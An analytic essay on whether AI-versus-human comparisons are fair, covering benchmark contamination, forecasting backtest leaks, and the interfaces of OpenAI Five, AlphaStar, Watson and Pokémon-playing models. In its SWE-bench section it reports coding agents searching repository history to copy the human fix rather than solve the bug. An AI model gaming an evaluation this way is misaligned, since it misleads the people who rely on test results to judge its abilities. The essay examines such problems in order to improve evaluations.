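Humans can also use their knowledge of a particular machine against it. Kasparov had prepared an "anticomputer" strategy of slow, cautious play, which worked only in game 1. Test writers can also put particular models at a disadvantage. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that the organizers of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This makes those five look worse than they are and gives any new model an artificial advantage.

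### From copied answers to endless practice

Language models rarely face a single opponent, so disputes about their prior knowledge are mostly about what they knew of the test. Contamination, which varies in degree, is the presence of test questions or answers, or close copies of them, in a system's training data or in material it can look up.

In the simplest case, a model's training data contains a verbatim copy of the test questions and answers. This can happen unintentionally when researchers post a benchmark online and a developer collects text from the web to train a model. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found over 45% overlap between training text and some question-answering benchmarks. In another test, GPT-4 correctly filled in masked answers from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, 57% of the time. That is well above chance, but anyone who knows the subject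 can work out some of the answers, so the figure doesn't mean that the model had memorized 57% of the test.

Developers can remove verbatim copies by searching for long runs of words that the training text shares with the test. This filter misses paraphrases, and a model that has learned a reworded question may still know the answer. Wohnig and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's Llama 4 gained a lot from paraphrases planted in its training data. Outsiders struggle to check such claims because they usually know only part of the training data a developer used.

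Keeping a test secret may not protect it if its questions closely resemble the public ones. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how this could happen with two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In these puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize kept the test puzzles private and made each one reasonably distinct. But a developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, train it on the reasoning that worked, and repeat. After millions of puzzles, few kinds of rule are still unfamiliar to the model.

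Whether heavy practice is unfair depends on what the test is for. Few people would object to a chess program that had played millions of games, since chess tournaments reward skill however the player acquired it. But ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well someone handles new problems, and heavy practice makes the problems familiar. People could practise too, but they take about 300 seconds on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, so a million puzzles would take one person more than 28 years of eight-hour days. The people who tested the puzzles for ARC Prize had no training.

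ARC Prize believes that such practice has happened, "either incidentally or intentionally", and cites evidence from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or which colour each number represented, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

The model had almost certainly learned the colour scheme from ARC material, and recognized the format without being told. If it had picked two different names at random from the ten ARC colours, it would have matched both numbers one time in 90. The scheme doesn't follow a general convention either, since the standard colour codes for computer terminals make 3 yellow and 6 cyan.

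This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC data, but much weaker evidence of dense training on lookalike puzzles. ARC Prize publishes its training puzzles, and a model could have learned the colours from those, or from other people's code and discussions. The evidence doesn't suggest that Gemini had seen the private puzzles, and it can't show how much any practice raised the score, because the names of the colours don't help solve a puzzle.

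Shuffling the numbers, so that 3 stands for a different colour throughout, could help show whether the model had been relying on the familiar format. The logic of the puzzles would stay the same, so a large fall in the score would suggest that it had. An unchanged score would be less informative, since a model that had practised millions of rules might apply them just as well under a new coding. ARC Prize now recommends using private puzzles quite unlike the public ones, which is a better test of dense practice.

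### Fixes left in the repository

A system can also find the answers during the test. SWE-bench tests whether AI agents can repair software. Its best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, uses 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. An agent receives a description of the bug and the project's code from before a human programmer fixed it.

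Programmers store such code with a history of every change. To set up a problem, the benchmark has to rewind the project and remove all later history. In 2025 this removal turned out to be incomplete, so an agent that searched the history could find the fix it was supposed to write. The maintainers called this a classic bug and patched the code that hides later changes. They said it seemed to affect only more recent models, perhaps because training had taught these models to exploit shortcuts. They also began working to make records of the agents' runs easier for outsiders to inspect.

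Searching a project's history is a normal and useful part of programming, but the history can't contain the fix for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. An agent that copies a fix from the history therefore doesn't show that it can repair new bugs. Giving human programmers the same access would have made the contest more equal but not a better test, because they could have copied the fix too.

To measure how much such shortcuts matter, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, reran two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. It deleted the project history before each run and blocked nearly all internet access, then reported a growing gap between these results and those from the standard setup. The comparison is useful, but blocking the internet also prevents an agent from reading documentation, so copied answers may not explain the whole gap. Cursor also prefers its own benchmark,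 which is based on private code.

Patching the history could not remove what models had already learned in training. By 2026 OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified to evaluate its models, and recommended SWE-bench Pro as better but still imperfect. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce original human fixes. It also audited 27.6% of the problems, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems) had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that remembers the original fix can pass such a test even when it rejects other correct solutions.

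Even when a model hasn't seen the answers in advance, passing a benchmark's tests may not show that its code is acceptable. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to review AI-written fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, and found that the maintainers would reject many of them. The benchmark can still reveal large differences between models, but by 2026 a high score on it was poor evidence of matching human programmers. To avoid contamination, *SWE-rebench* (2025) continually collects new tasks, so that models can be tested on bugs more recent than their training data.

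### Predicting events that have already happened

When people and a machine forecast future events, neither can have seen the answers. But waiting for the events takes months or years, so researchers often use a backtest, in which they ask a model about past events and try to restrict it to what people knew at some earlier date. The human forecasts used for comparison usually come from people who made them before the events happened.

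*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways in which later information can leak into backtests, which test a model on past questions whose answers are already known. For example, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher can only know the answer already if it is no. A model that detects the backtest can infer this without any information about her health.

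Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set gave away the answer in roughly this way, as did at least 10% in another. The effect on a score is modest but can matter in a close contest. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A model that scores 0.18 on ordinary questions and perfectly answers those that give away the answer would average about 0.173 on the first set and 0.162 on the second.

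Questions that researchers write after the event from news reports can be worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would think to ask this beforehand, which suggests that the answer is yes. On one dataset of this kind, even weak classifiers could use such patterns to answer more than 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly.

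Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "Nihon Hidankyo", the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to earlier that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because they are selected by a present-day search engine. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned many results about American politics, although the date became politically famous only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

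A model's training data may also include information about events after its stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They admit that this might have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't work reliably. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models being poor at judging when information they learned became available. It proposes splitting a model's reasoning into separate claims, dating each one, and allowing only those that pass this date check.

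A live tournament removes these leaks more simply, because everyone has to submit forecasts before the outcome exists. Some difficulties that Paleka and colleagues raise remain. A model may copy probabilities that human forecasters have published, in which case matching them shows little independent skill. Luck can also decide who finishes first. If many questions depend on the same election, a forecaster who bets everything on one candidate has a better chance of finishing first than one who gives honest probabilities, but also a good chance of finishing near the bottom.

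AI systems did very well in live forecasting contests in 2026. In September they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines that no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a separate comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but it was 20 points a year before.

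Leaked outcomes can't explain either result. The team comparison is probably the better guide to typical ability, since one forecaster's lucky bets matter less in a team of ten than at the top of a leaderboard. It suggests the best bots had roughly caught up with professionals on questions of this kind.

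## Reading the game's data instead of the screen

Some differences in information arise only during play. Programs that play video games often receive lists of numbers from the game's software instead of looking at the screen. These numbers describe each character's position, health and abilities. A system's observation space is everything it receives as input during a task. Its action space is everything it can do, including the form in which it issues commands.

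Critics often complain that such a program sees more than a person does. That complaint can mean different things, and Dota 2 has examples of all of them. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight across a large map. Each player controls a "hero" with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying a building in the enemy's base.

- The rules hide some facts from every player. A "fog of war" covers any part of the map where a team has no units or buildings nearby, so it can't see what the other team is doing there.
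- Players can get other facts by spending time or attention. Anyone may check what a visible enemy is carrying, but a person has to click on that enemy to find out, and can't watch another part of the map in the meantime.
- Some facts are out of human reach although the rules don't hide them. The screen shows two heroes and the gap between them, but nobody can measure the gap exactly in the middle of a fight. OpenAI's Dota program could calculate the precise range of its attacks, as The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) noted.

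Almost everyone would call seeing through the fog cheating, so it causes little argument. Exact distances cause more, but both sides at least agree on what the advantage is, and it resembles very good eyesight. Most disputes are about facts that people can find out only with time and effort. Defenders correctly say that the program and the person have access to the same information, but the program also knows far more at any given moment, as critics point out. The rules determine what a player may find out, but the time and effort it takes depend on the design of the screen and on human eyes and hands.

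Looking up this information can take a lot of time. Suppose it takes a second to click on an enemy hero and read its health and items. A player who wants information on all five enemies that is never more than ten seconds old would spend half their time checking. Five teammates could each follow one enemy, but then they would have to keep telling one another what they saw. Deciding what to check is therefore part of playing well, and a program that receives all the information automatically doesn't have to do it.

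### What OpenAI Five received and did

OpenAI's first Dota program played only one-on-one games. In August 2017 it beat the well-known professional Dendi on stage at The International, the game's annual championship, according to OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017). The machine-learning blogger Alex Irpan (2019) recalls that visitors who tried an older version there found many exploits that beat it. OpenAI (2018) announced that the program's successor, OpenAI Five, which controlled a full team, had started to beat amateur teams by June 2018.

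*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the final version, in which five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero. About 7.5 times a second, each copy received roughly 16,000 values, most of them about individual units. It could follow up to 189 units. For each one, it received the position, the direction it faced, its speed, its attack damage and its health at each of the last 16 steps (about two seconds). For each hero, it also received the items carried and the time until each item and spell could be used again. The programmers also wrote code to estimate some facts that the game doesn't display directly, such as how long ago a unit last attacked.

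A person sees one part of the map at a time, and has to click to look elsewhere or to read the temporary effects on a unit. Berner and colleagues write that they were careful to give the program only information that a human player could also find. They left out a few small things that people can see. They used data instead of images because they wanted to study strategy, not vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation required.

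The final version of OpenAI Five didn't see through the fog. When an enemy hero disappeared into it, the network kept receiving the values from the last moment the hero was visible. But the project's log for 18 August 2018 includes the entry "remove 'cheating' observations", with no description of what they were. The removal came after OpenAI Five had played a public match and three private games that month, but before its games at The International and all later games, including the match against the world champions.

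Giving commands was also easier for the program. A person presses a key and then moves the mouse to the target. OpenAI Five selected an action (about eight were available at a typical moment), a target from the list of units, and if necessary a point on a nine-by-nine grid around a unit. It could not miss a target by a few pixels, although the grid was less precise than a mouse.

The program took an average of 217 milliseconds to react to an unexpected event. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second, and the network received four frames at a time and computed its response while the next four ran. The event could fall on any of the first four frames, so the response came 5 to 8 frames later, or 6.5 on average. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a visual signal in a laboratory, and Berner and colleagues think people are probably slower in a real game.

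In July 2018 OpenAI raised the program's reaction delay from 80 to 200 milliseconds and saw no sign that this changed how it played. OpenAI concluded that the program's strength came more from teamwork than from reflexes. That may be right, but the average delay is a poor measure of the advantage the program gained from information it received without having to look for it. The program reacted equally fast to an event anywhere in its team's view, whereas a person reacts in 250 milliseconds only when already looking at the right place.

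### Cheating, or a different way of playing

Canaan and colleagues report that a 2018 article in the magazine Motherboard called OpenAI Five's advantages "basically cheating". Tournaments had disqualified people for using mice programmed to carry out several commands at once, and the article compared OpenAI Five to a whole team with such mice and telepathy. It said the program should learn from the picture on the screen.

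The point about mice is good because it shows that the Dota community already considered some interface advantages between people illegitimate. The telepathy charge is only partly right. Dota's ordinary rules let teammates share their vision, so the program gained no advantage from doing so. But people have to talk to coordinate, while five copies of one network with nearly identical inputs can act alike without talking. In the final version, the copies also pooled part of their processed inputs at every step, though each kept its own memory of the game.

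Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Falmouth University, wrote a more favourable review. According to Canaan and colleagues, he liked the project overall but pointed to moments when the bots interrupted a spell or combined powerful abilities in ways that looked impossible for people, despite the 200-millisecond delay. He also warned that brilliant team fights could make the program seem better at the whole game than it was. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Clickuorice Allsorts*, he suggested that people might want to rethink the idea of humans playing against computers.

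Alex Irpan had also written in June that the program could observe the game far better than any human could (Irpan, 2018). After the 2019 match, he thought the program looked more like a player with very good mechanical skills than a superhuman one.

Berner and colleagues state that they do not believe the differences in input introduced significant bias into the comparison with people, but they give no measurement to support this. Their experiments vary the amount of training data, the rewards and the number of heroes, but in all of them the network receives data on every visible unit at once. They could have tested the effect of this without rendering images, by sending the network data only on units inside a window that it had to move around the map. DeepMind made a similar change to its StarCraft program, AlphaStar.

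Canaan and colleagues defend research on programs that read game data. They argue that if everyone had to start from pixels, nobody could make progress on game-playing until computer vision was close to solved, and that recognizing shapes is not what makes expert play interesting. This is a good reason to build such a program, but it doesn't show that the program beats people through better strategy, because reading a crowded screen under time pressure is one of the skills that separate good Dota players from bad ones.

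### Restrictions, losses and the win over OG

In June 2018 OpenAI Five played a much reduced version of Dota 2. Both teams used the same five heroes, and each hero had its own invulnerable courier to deliver items, instead of sharing one vulnerable courier with the team. Players could not fight Roshan, a powerful monster that yields a valuable reward. They also could not become invisible or place wards, which are items that let a team see into the fog. The bans on wards and invisibility removed much of the contest over what each team could see.

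After complaints from players, OpenAI dropped most of these restrictions. By August the program could choose from 18 heroes, use wards and fight Roshan, and later that month it switched to a single courier. The final version still limited both sides to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and banned items that let a player control several units at once.

| Date | Opponent | Result for OpenAI Five | Conditions |
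| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 August 2018 | Five players from the top 0.05%, four with professional experience | Won 2, lost 1 | Five invulnerable couriers; the audience chose the program's heroes in the lost game |
| 9 August 2018, private | Team Secret | Won 1, lost 2 | Several couriers |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | Lost both | One courier; a third party chose the heroes |
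| October 2018 to February 2019, private | Team Lithium, SG Esports and Alliance | Won all 10 | One courier |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 | One courier; both teams chose from 17 heroes |

OpenAI did not think the courier was responsible for the losses at The International, although the program's aggressive style relied on a constant supply of healing items and it had trained with a single courier for only six days. Computing's *Video games, not killer robots, might hold the future of AI* says the switch to a single courier certainly had an effect. But the opponents were also much stronger than before, and the program had not chosen its own heroes, so we can't tell from the two matches how much each change mattered.

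The choice of heroes seems to have mattered a great deal. Before each game on 5 August, the program estimated its chance of winning from the heroes alone. OpenAI (2018) reported estimates of 95% and 76.2% for the two games it won, and 2.9% for the game in which the audience gave it an awkward team. These estimates assume that both sides play like the program, but the side with the higher estimated chance won all three games.

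Limiting the game to 17 heroes made this easier, because they give only 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams. OpenAI could calculate the program's chance of winning for every pair in advance and search for the best choice at each turn. All 117 heroes would give about 22 quadrillion pairs, too many for this method. Before the first game against OG, the human team's opening choice alone raised the program's estimate of its chance of winning from 52.8% to 65.1%.

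People also had to play without most of the heroes they knew. Cook told Computing that professionals are used to the balance among all the heroes and would not know the new relationships within a small group. The program had practised with almost nothing else, and this experience probably favoured it.

OpenAI tried to remove this limit too. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17. But when OpenAI (2019) trained a version with up to 25 heroes, it played the new ones only at about the 95th percentile of players, which was too weak for professional opponents. The second result is more informative because the small experiment covered only the early stage of training.

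OpenAI credited the win over OG to eight times as much training computation. By then the program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota against itself, up from 10,000 at The International. It won 99.9% of games against the version that had lost there. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because OpenAI ran the comparison on a release of the game that the older version had never trained on.

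Two games are a small sample, since an evenly matched opponent would win both a quarter of the time. But counting the ten private wins, OpenAI Five had won twelve games in a row against professionals, which would happen about once in 4,000 tries if each game were a coin toss. According to Irpan, OG had dropped to 11th in one ranking by then, but he didn't think it mattered much. He was more interested in a comment by N0tail, one of OG's players, who was sure his team would take at least one game out of five and would win very reliably if they could play fifty.

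OpenAI then let the public play for four days. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. People had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some of them before the main game began. Without those games, its win rate was still 99.0%. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams won a game, but one of them won ten in a row, so N0tail's confidence may have been justified. Most public opponents had little time to study the program.

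The losses in 2018 show that direct access to the game's data and easy commands were not enough to beat professionals. The program improved enormously over the following months while its interface stayed broadly the same, so better play must explain most of the improvement. But this doesn't show that the final version could have won without the interface. A strong strategist with perfect awareness might beat OG but lose when using a mouse and a screen, just as the program in the key-finding game lost only when both of its advantages were removed. OpenAI Five showed that a program can beat champions at a restricted version of Dota 2 when it plays through a better interface than theirs, but how much of its lead came from strategy is unknown.

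### Hidden information used only in training

Some programs are given information that the rules hide, but only during training. The mahjong program described in *Suphx* (2020) is one example. In mahjong, each of four players holds private tiles and draws new ones from a face-down wall. The developers first trained an "oracle" version that could see everyone's tiles and the wall, then gradually removed this information as training continued, until the program played with only what an ordinary player can see.

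The extra information helps because luck makes it hard to learn from results. Suppose a better discard is worth 1 point on average, but the hidden tiles make the result of a hand vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. A program would need about 400 hands before the average benefit was twice its standard error. If seeing the hidden tiles let the program discount enough of the luck to reduce the standard deviation to 2 points, it would need about 16 hands.

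AlphaStar used a related method. During training, one network chose actions and another estimated how well the game was going. When an action led to a better position than estimated, the first network became more likely to choose it in future. Only the estimating network was given information about the whole game, including what the opponent's side could see. A program can play without these estimates once training is over. Berner and colleagues did not use this method for OpenAI Five, but thought it was promising.

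Seeing an opponent's tiles in practice games doesn't make the match itself unfair, because those tiles don't reveal what the next shuffled deal will be. People learn in a similar way when they go over a finished card game with all the hands face up, or watch a replay that shows both teams. Nobody would disqualify a poker player for studying televised games that show the players' cards.

The program has learned from far more such games than any person could review, and from a perfect record of each. A critic might object to this, but the objection is to the amount of practice and would apply equally to a program that had practised with hidden tiles. It would be much stronger if the practice games included the deals used in the match or private records of the particular opponent, since either would give the program advance knowledge of the contest.

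If a program trained with hidden information, its developer could not say that it had learned mahjong under the same conditions as a person, or compare the number of games each had needed without mentioning the extra help. Organizers can check that the finished program no longer gets this help by giving it the same visible tiles several times and changing only the hidden ones. If its choices vary by more than its usual randomness, it is still receiving hidden information.

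### Pokémon with a map and without one

In Dota, the program directly received information that human players had to work to get. When language models began playing Pokémon in 2025, they were the ones at a disadvantage. Models that year were bad at seeing things that are obvious to a child, such as a wall blocking the way, so their developers supplied that information in other forms.

Pokémon is a slow game in which the player explores towns, caves and mazes, collects creatures and wins badges by beating eight gym leaders. David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, set up a public stream of Claude playing Pokémon Red. A software engineer known as Joel Z, who has no connection to Google, then set up one of Google's Gemini playing the almost identical Pokémon Blue. Each built his own harness.

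| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image | Screenshot with coordinates marked on it | Screenshot with a grid and more detailed labels |
| Data from the game's memory | Yes | Yes, including the player's position and details of the map |
| Text map | No | Yes, showing areas already explored |
| Finding a route | A tool that walks to a chosen spot on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that plans routes, even across a whole explored map |

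By April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 68,000 actions, compared with Claude's 215,000. Some Google employees presented this as a success for their model. But the action counts are hard to interpret. Claude had been stuck since about its 118,000th action, so its total depends heavily on when one stops counting. A tool that walks to a chosen spot can also replace several button presses with one request.

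The harness clearly affected the result. Gemini became so confused in one maze that Joel told it directly to stay on that floor and solve it, but it left anyway. He then added the route-planning copy of Gemini, and Gemini got through the maze. Because he was still changing the harness during the run, the 68,000 actions were not all taken under the same conditions.

On his page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Joel asked readers not to treat the project as a benchmark, because the two models had different tools and received different information. He started a second run in May with no planned interventions, alongside a new run by Claude, and repeated that it was not a serious race.

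He did defend the text map against the charge of cheating. He argued that people naturally build a map in their heads as they play, and that language models could not yet do this on their own. The map showed only places Gemini had already visited, so it supplied roughly what a person would see at a glance or remember from a few minutes ago.

This is a reasonable answer to someone who compares Gemini with a person, but it goes a little too far. People forget corridors and lose track of where they are, so a written map with exact positions is more reliable than a person's memory. Making sense of a maze is also one of the few difficult things in Pokémon. The map is a sensible aid for testing how well a model plans when it knows where everything is, but it replaces some of the skill that a test of playing Pokémon should measure. The argument doesn't apply to the comparison between Gemini and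 Claude, because Claude had no such map.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. It said the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled even with helpful tools. Anthropic did not publish the harness or the number of actions or attempts.

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze tried to reproduce the start of that run. Each turn, Fable 5 received a plain screenshot and its own notes, and could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. The game was a Chinese fan translation. The model won its first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40, and reached the next route before the run ended at 2,000 turns. This is a single run covering one of the eight badges, but qingze published the code, the logs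 and every screenshot, so others can check it.

Such checks are useful because people use "vision-only" loosely. qingze examined nine publicly available Pokémon harnesses and found only one that showed the model nothing but screenshots. Some that advertised play from the screen alone also read coordinates from the game's memory. Even qingze's own description seems inconsistent, since the game reportedly kept running while the model thought, but the in-game clock advanced only about 19 minutes in a session of nearly seven hours. The game probably stopped between turns, which would matter a lot in Dota but very little in Pokémon.

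The runs show that a model no longer needs a text map, data from the game's memory or a route-planner to make progress in Pokémon, so critics can't say that Fable 5 relied on a harness to see the game. But the runs don't show that the model was working out an unfamiliar world from pictures. On turn 78 it wrote in its notes that it would have to fetch "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city, though the game didn't mention the parcel until turn 219. The model also referred to places by their English names while reading Chinese text, and tried to recall the team of an opponent it recognized from his opening line. Its instructions had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon.

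This is very strong evidence that Fable 5 had learned the plot from its training data, which is full of guides to the game. How much this helped is less clear. qingze ran the same model in the same harness on Pokémon Crystal, which is set in a different region, and the model failed to get past an early route in 763 turns and three attempts. In FireRed, it had crossed its first route in both directions and delivered the parcel by turn 278. qingze concludes that the model's fluency depends on how well it can recall the game.

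The failure in Crystal fits that explanation only loosely. The model had the right destination and the right rule for ledges, which it could jump down but not climb. It couldn't find the gap, which seems more like a vision or navigation problem than the lack of a plot summary. It may have memorized the layout of the FireRed route, or that route may be easier. One run on each game isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

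qingze plans to test the model on a version of FireRed with a rearranged map, which it cannot have memorized. This could show whether the model relies on memory or on the screen. If a city has moved from the north to the east, a model that relies on memory will keep walking north, while one that relies on the screen should lose little time.

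## Speed limits and the AlphaStar matches

Speed hardly matters in Pokémon because the game waits for the model's input. In other contests, acting faster is a direct advantage, and machines are often faster for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Organizers usually respond by making the machine use the same equipment as people or by capping how often it may act, but the machine can meet either condition and still keep most of its advantage.

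### Watson's buzzer

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, arguably its two best contestants to that point. On the show, the host reads a clue aloud while the players read it on a board. When he finishes, a staff member switches on a light, and the first player to press a buzzer may answer. The player gains the clue's value for a right answer and loses it for a wrong one.

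Watson couldn't see or hear. *How Watson "sees," "hears," and "speaks" to play Jeopardy!* (Gondek, 2010) explained that it received each clue as text when the clue appeared on the board, and an electronic signal when the light came on to allow contestants to buzz. It then had to press an ordinary *Jeopardy!* buzzer with a mechanical thumb. The show left out clues that used pictures or sound, as it does for contestants with impaired sight or hearing. IEEE Spectrum reported that IBM considered the design fair, and added that some might disagree.

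David Gondek, who worked on Watson, pointed out that people had an advantage too. They could hear the host finishing the clue and time their press for the moment the light came on, whereas Watson could only react to the signal. A person who timed it perfectly would beat Watson's fastest reaction. But people had to get the timing right repeatedly, while Watson was fast every time it had an answer ready.

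IBM's paper *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) estimated that when both opponents also wanted to answer, Watson won the buzz about 80% of the time against average contestants, 73% against champions and 70% against players at the level of the ten best in the show's records. Three equally fast players would each win a third of the time.

Suppose all three players want to answer 40 clues worth $1,000 each, and each player is right 90% of the time, so an answer gains $800 on average. If Watson buzzes first on 70% of the clues, it answers 28 and gains $22,400, while each opponent answers 6 and gains $4,800. (This ignores the opponents' second chance after a wrong answer.) Watson finishes with more than four times as much money as either opponent, even though all three know the same amount.

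Jennings made roughly this complaint. Moseman, in *"What Is Champion?" IBM's Watson Seals Its Jeopardy Victory*, quotes his view that the "fastest thumb" wins more games between people than the fastest brain, and that the thumb's speed matters even more when an electric current moves it. According to Computerwoche, he called the games "scrupulously fair", but also wrote that Watson without its "buzzer edge" was not yet good enough to beat top players. He was impressed by the rest of the machine, and wrote in Slate that its techniques for unravelling clues sounded just like his own.

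The 70% estimate supports Jennings on the size of the buzzer advantage. It is harder to say whether Watson would have lost without it. One could test this in the simulator that IBM used to develop Watson's betting, by setting Watson's share of contested buzzes to one third. The simulator was quite accurate, predicting that Watson would win 72.4% of its 55 practice games against former champions, when it actually won 70.9%. Watson had to answer well to benefit from its speed, because wrong answers cost money, but its winning margin is weak evidence of who knew more.

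### Ten wins at StarCraft II

Speed matters far more in StarCraft II, a war game without turns. Each player gathers resources, builds a base, trains an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base, all at the same time. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which need such different strategies that professionals usually specialize in one. Like Dota 2, StarCraft II has a fog of war. Its screen also shows only part of the map in detail, so players have to keep moving the camera and can't watch two distant battles at once.

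Players measure speed in actions per minute, or APM. Professionals make several hundred, and their speed helps most in battle. A player who pulls each damaged unit back just before it dies, and directs the others to fire at the enemy's weakest units, can beat a larger army. For years, simple programs had been able to control dozens of units separately, but they lost to good players because the rest of their play was poor.

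DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games. Many versions of it then played against one another in a league, for up to 200 years of game time each. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals in secret test matches (*AlphaStar*, 2019). On 12 December 2018 it beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0, though he was playing Protoss rather than his usual Zerg. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0. The second result was much more impressive because DeepMind ranked MaNa among the ten strongest Protoss players.

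In these ten games, AlphaStar received a list of every unit on the map not hidden by the fog of war, and it could give orders anywhere without moving a camera. It selected units and targets directly, so it couldn't misclick or press the wrong key.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 600 actions per minute (APM) over any five seconds, 400 over fifteen, 320 over thirty and 300 over sixty. It took these values from statistics on human players, and consulted TLO and the game's maker, Blizzard. Across the matches, AlphaStar averaged 277 APM, MaNa 390 and TLO 678. AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it observed. DeepMind admitted that AlphaStar's actions might be more precise than a person's, but concluded that it had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or its view of the map.

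Many players did not believe this after watching the games. Five days later DeepMind added a clarification to its announcement, explaining that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

### What the replays show

StarCraft saves every game as a list of commands, so outsiders could check how fast AlphaStar acted. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) started with the second game against MaNa. The overall action rates suggested that AlphaStar had no speed advantage. It averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) to MaNa's 270, and in their fastest five seconds AlphaStar reached 495 APM and MaNa 615.

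Rick Korzekwa then looked at which commands made up those peaks. MaNa's came early in the game, when little was happening and he was using keyboard shortcuts to switch back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar's peak came in the battle that probably decided the game. It was moving units into MaNa's base while keeping them bunched together, picking off the most vulnerable defenders, lifting others off the ground to disable them, and giving a few orders at its own base.

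Actions like MaNa's can raise a player's APM without improving the play. Korzekwa averaged 130 APM against the game's built-in opponent when he added pointless commands and 50 when he didn't, and thought he played about equally well either way. Even when the actions are useful, a high peak APM can be easier to reach than it looks. The top player Serral reached 600 APM over ten seconds partly by repeating a single command to train new units, which a player can do by holding down a key.

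The relevant comparison was therefore speed in combat. Korzekwa asked users of a StarCraft forum to name exceptionally fast professionals, and found 51 tournament replays that included at least one of them. He discarded replays that no longer opened or that repeated players, maps or pairs of races, which left 15. For each player he recorded the three fastest five-second stretches and noted whether each was mainly combat. He then added two to four stretches of combat per player, and examined AlphaStar's five December games against MaNa.

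| Five-second stretches | APM |
| --- | --- |
| Professionals outside combat, common peaks | 550–600 |
| Professionals in combat, usual peaks | 200–350 |
| Professionals in combat, highest he could confirm without repeated or non-combat commands | 400–450 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
| Lowest peak with which AlphaStar beat MaNa | just under 500 |

A player gives about 42 commands in five seconds at 500 actions per minute (APM), compared with about 29 at 350 APM. AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM in combat 14 times, with no wasted keystrokes or misplaced clicks. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that it had probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to establish than many critics believed.

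He listed several weaknesses in his method. He isn't an expert player, and he judged by eye what counted as combat. His software timed some events a few seconds off, which matters when each stretch lasts only five seconds, and the choice of five seconds was somewhat arbitrary. The forum may also have overlooked some fast players.

Some of these problems probably make his conclusion safer, because choosing players for their speed and mistaking a burst of factory orders for combat both raise the human figures. But 15 replays are a small sample for estimating how fast people can be, and a larger one would probably contain faster bursts. There is good evidence that AlphaStar fought faster than professionals normally do, but weaker evidence that no human could match it.

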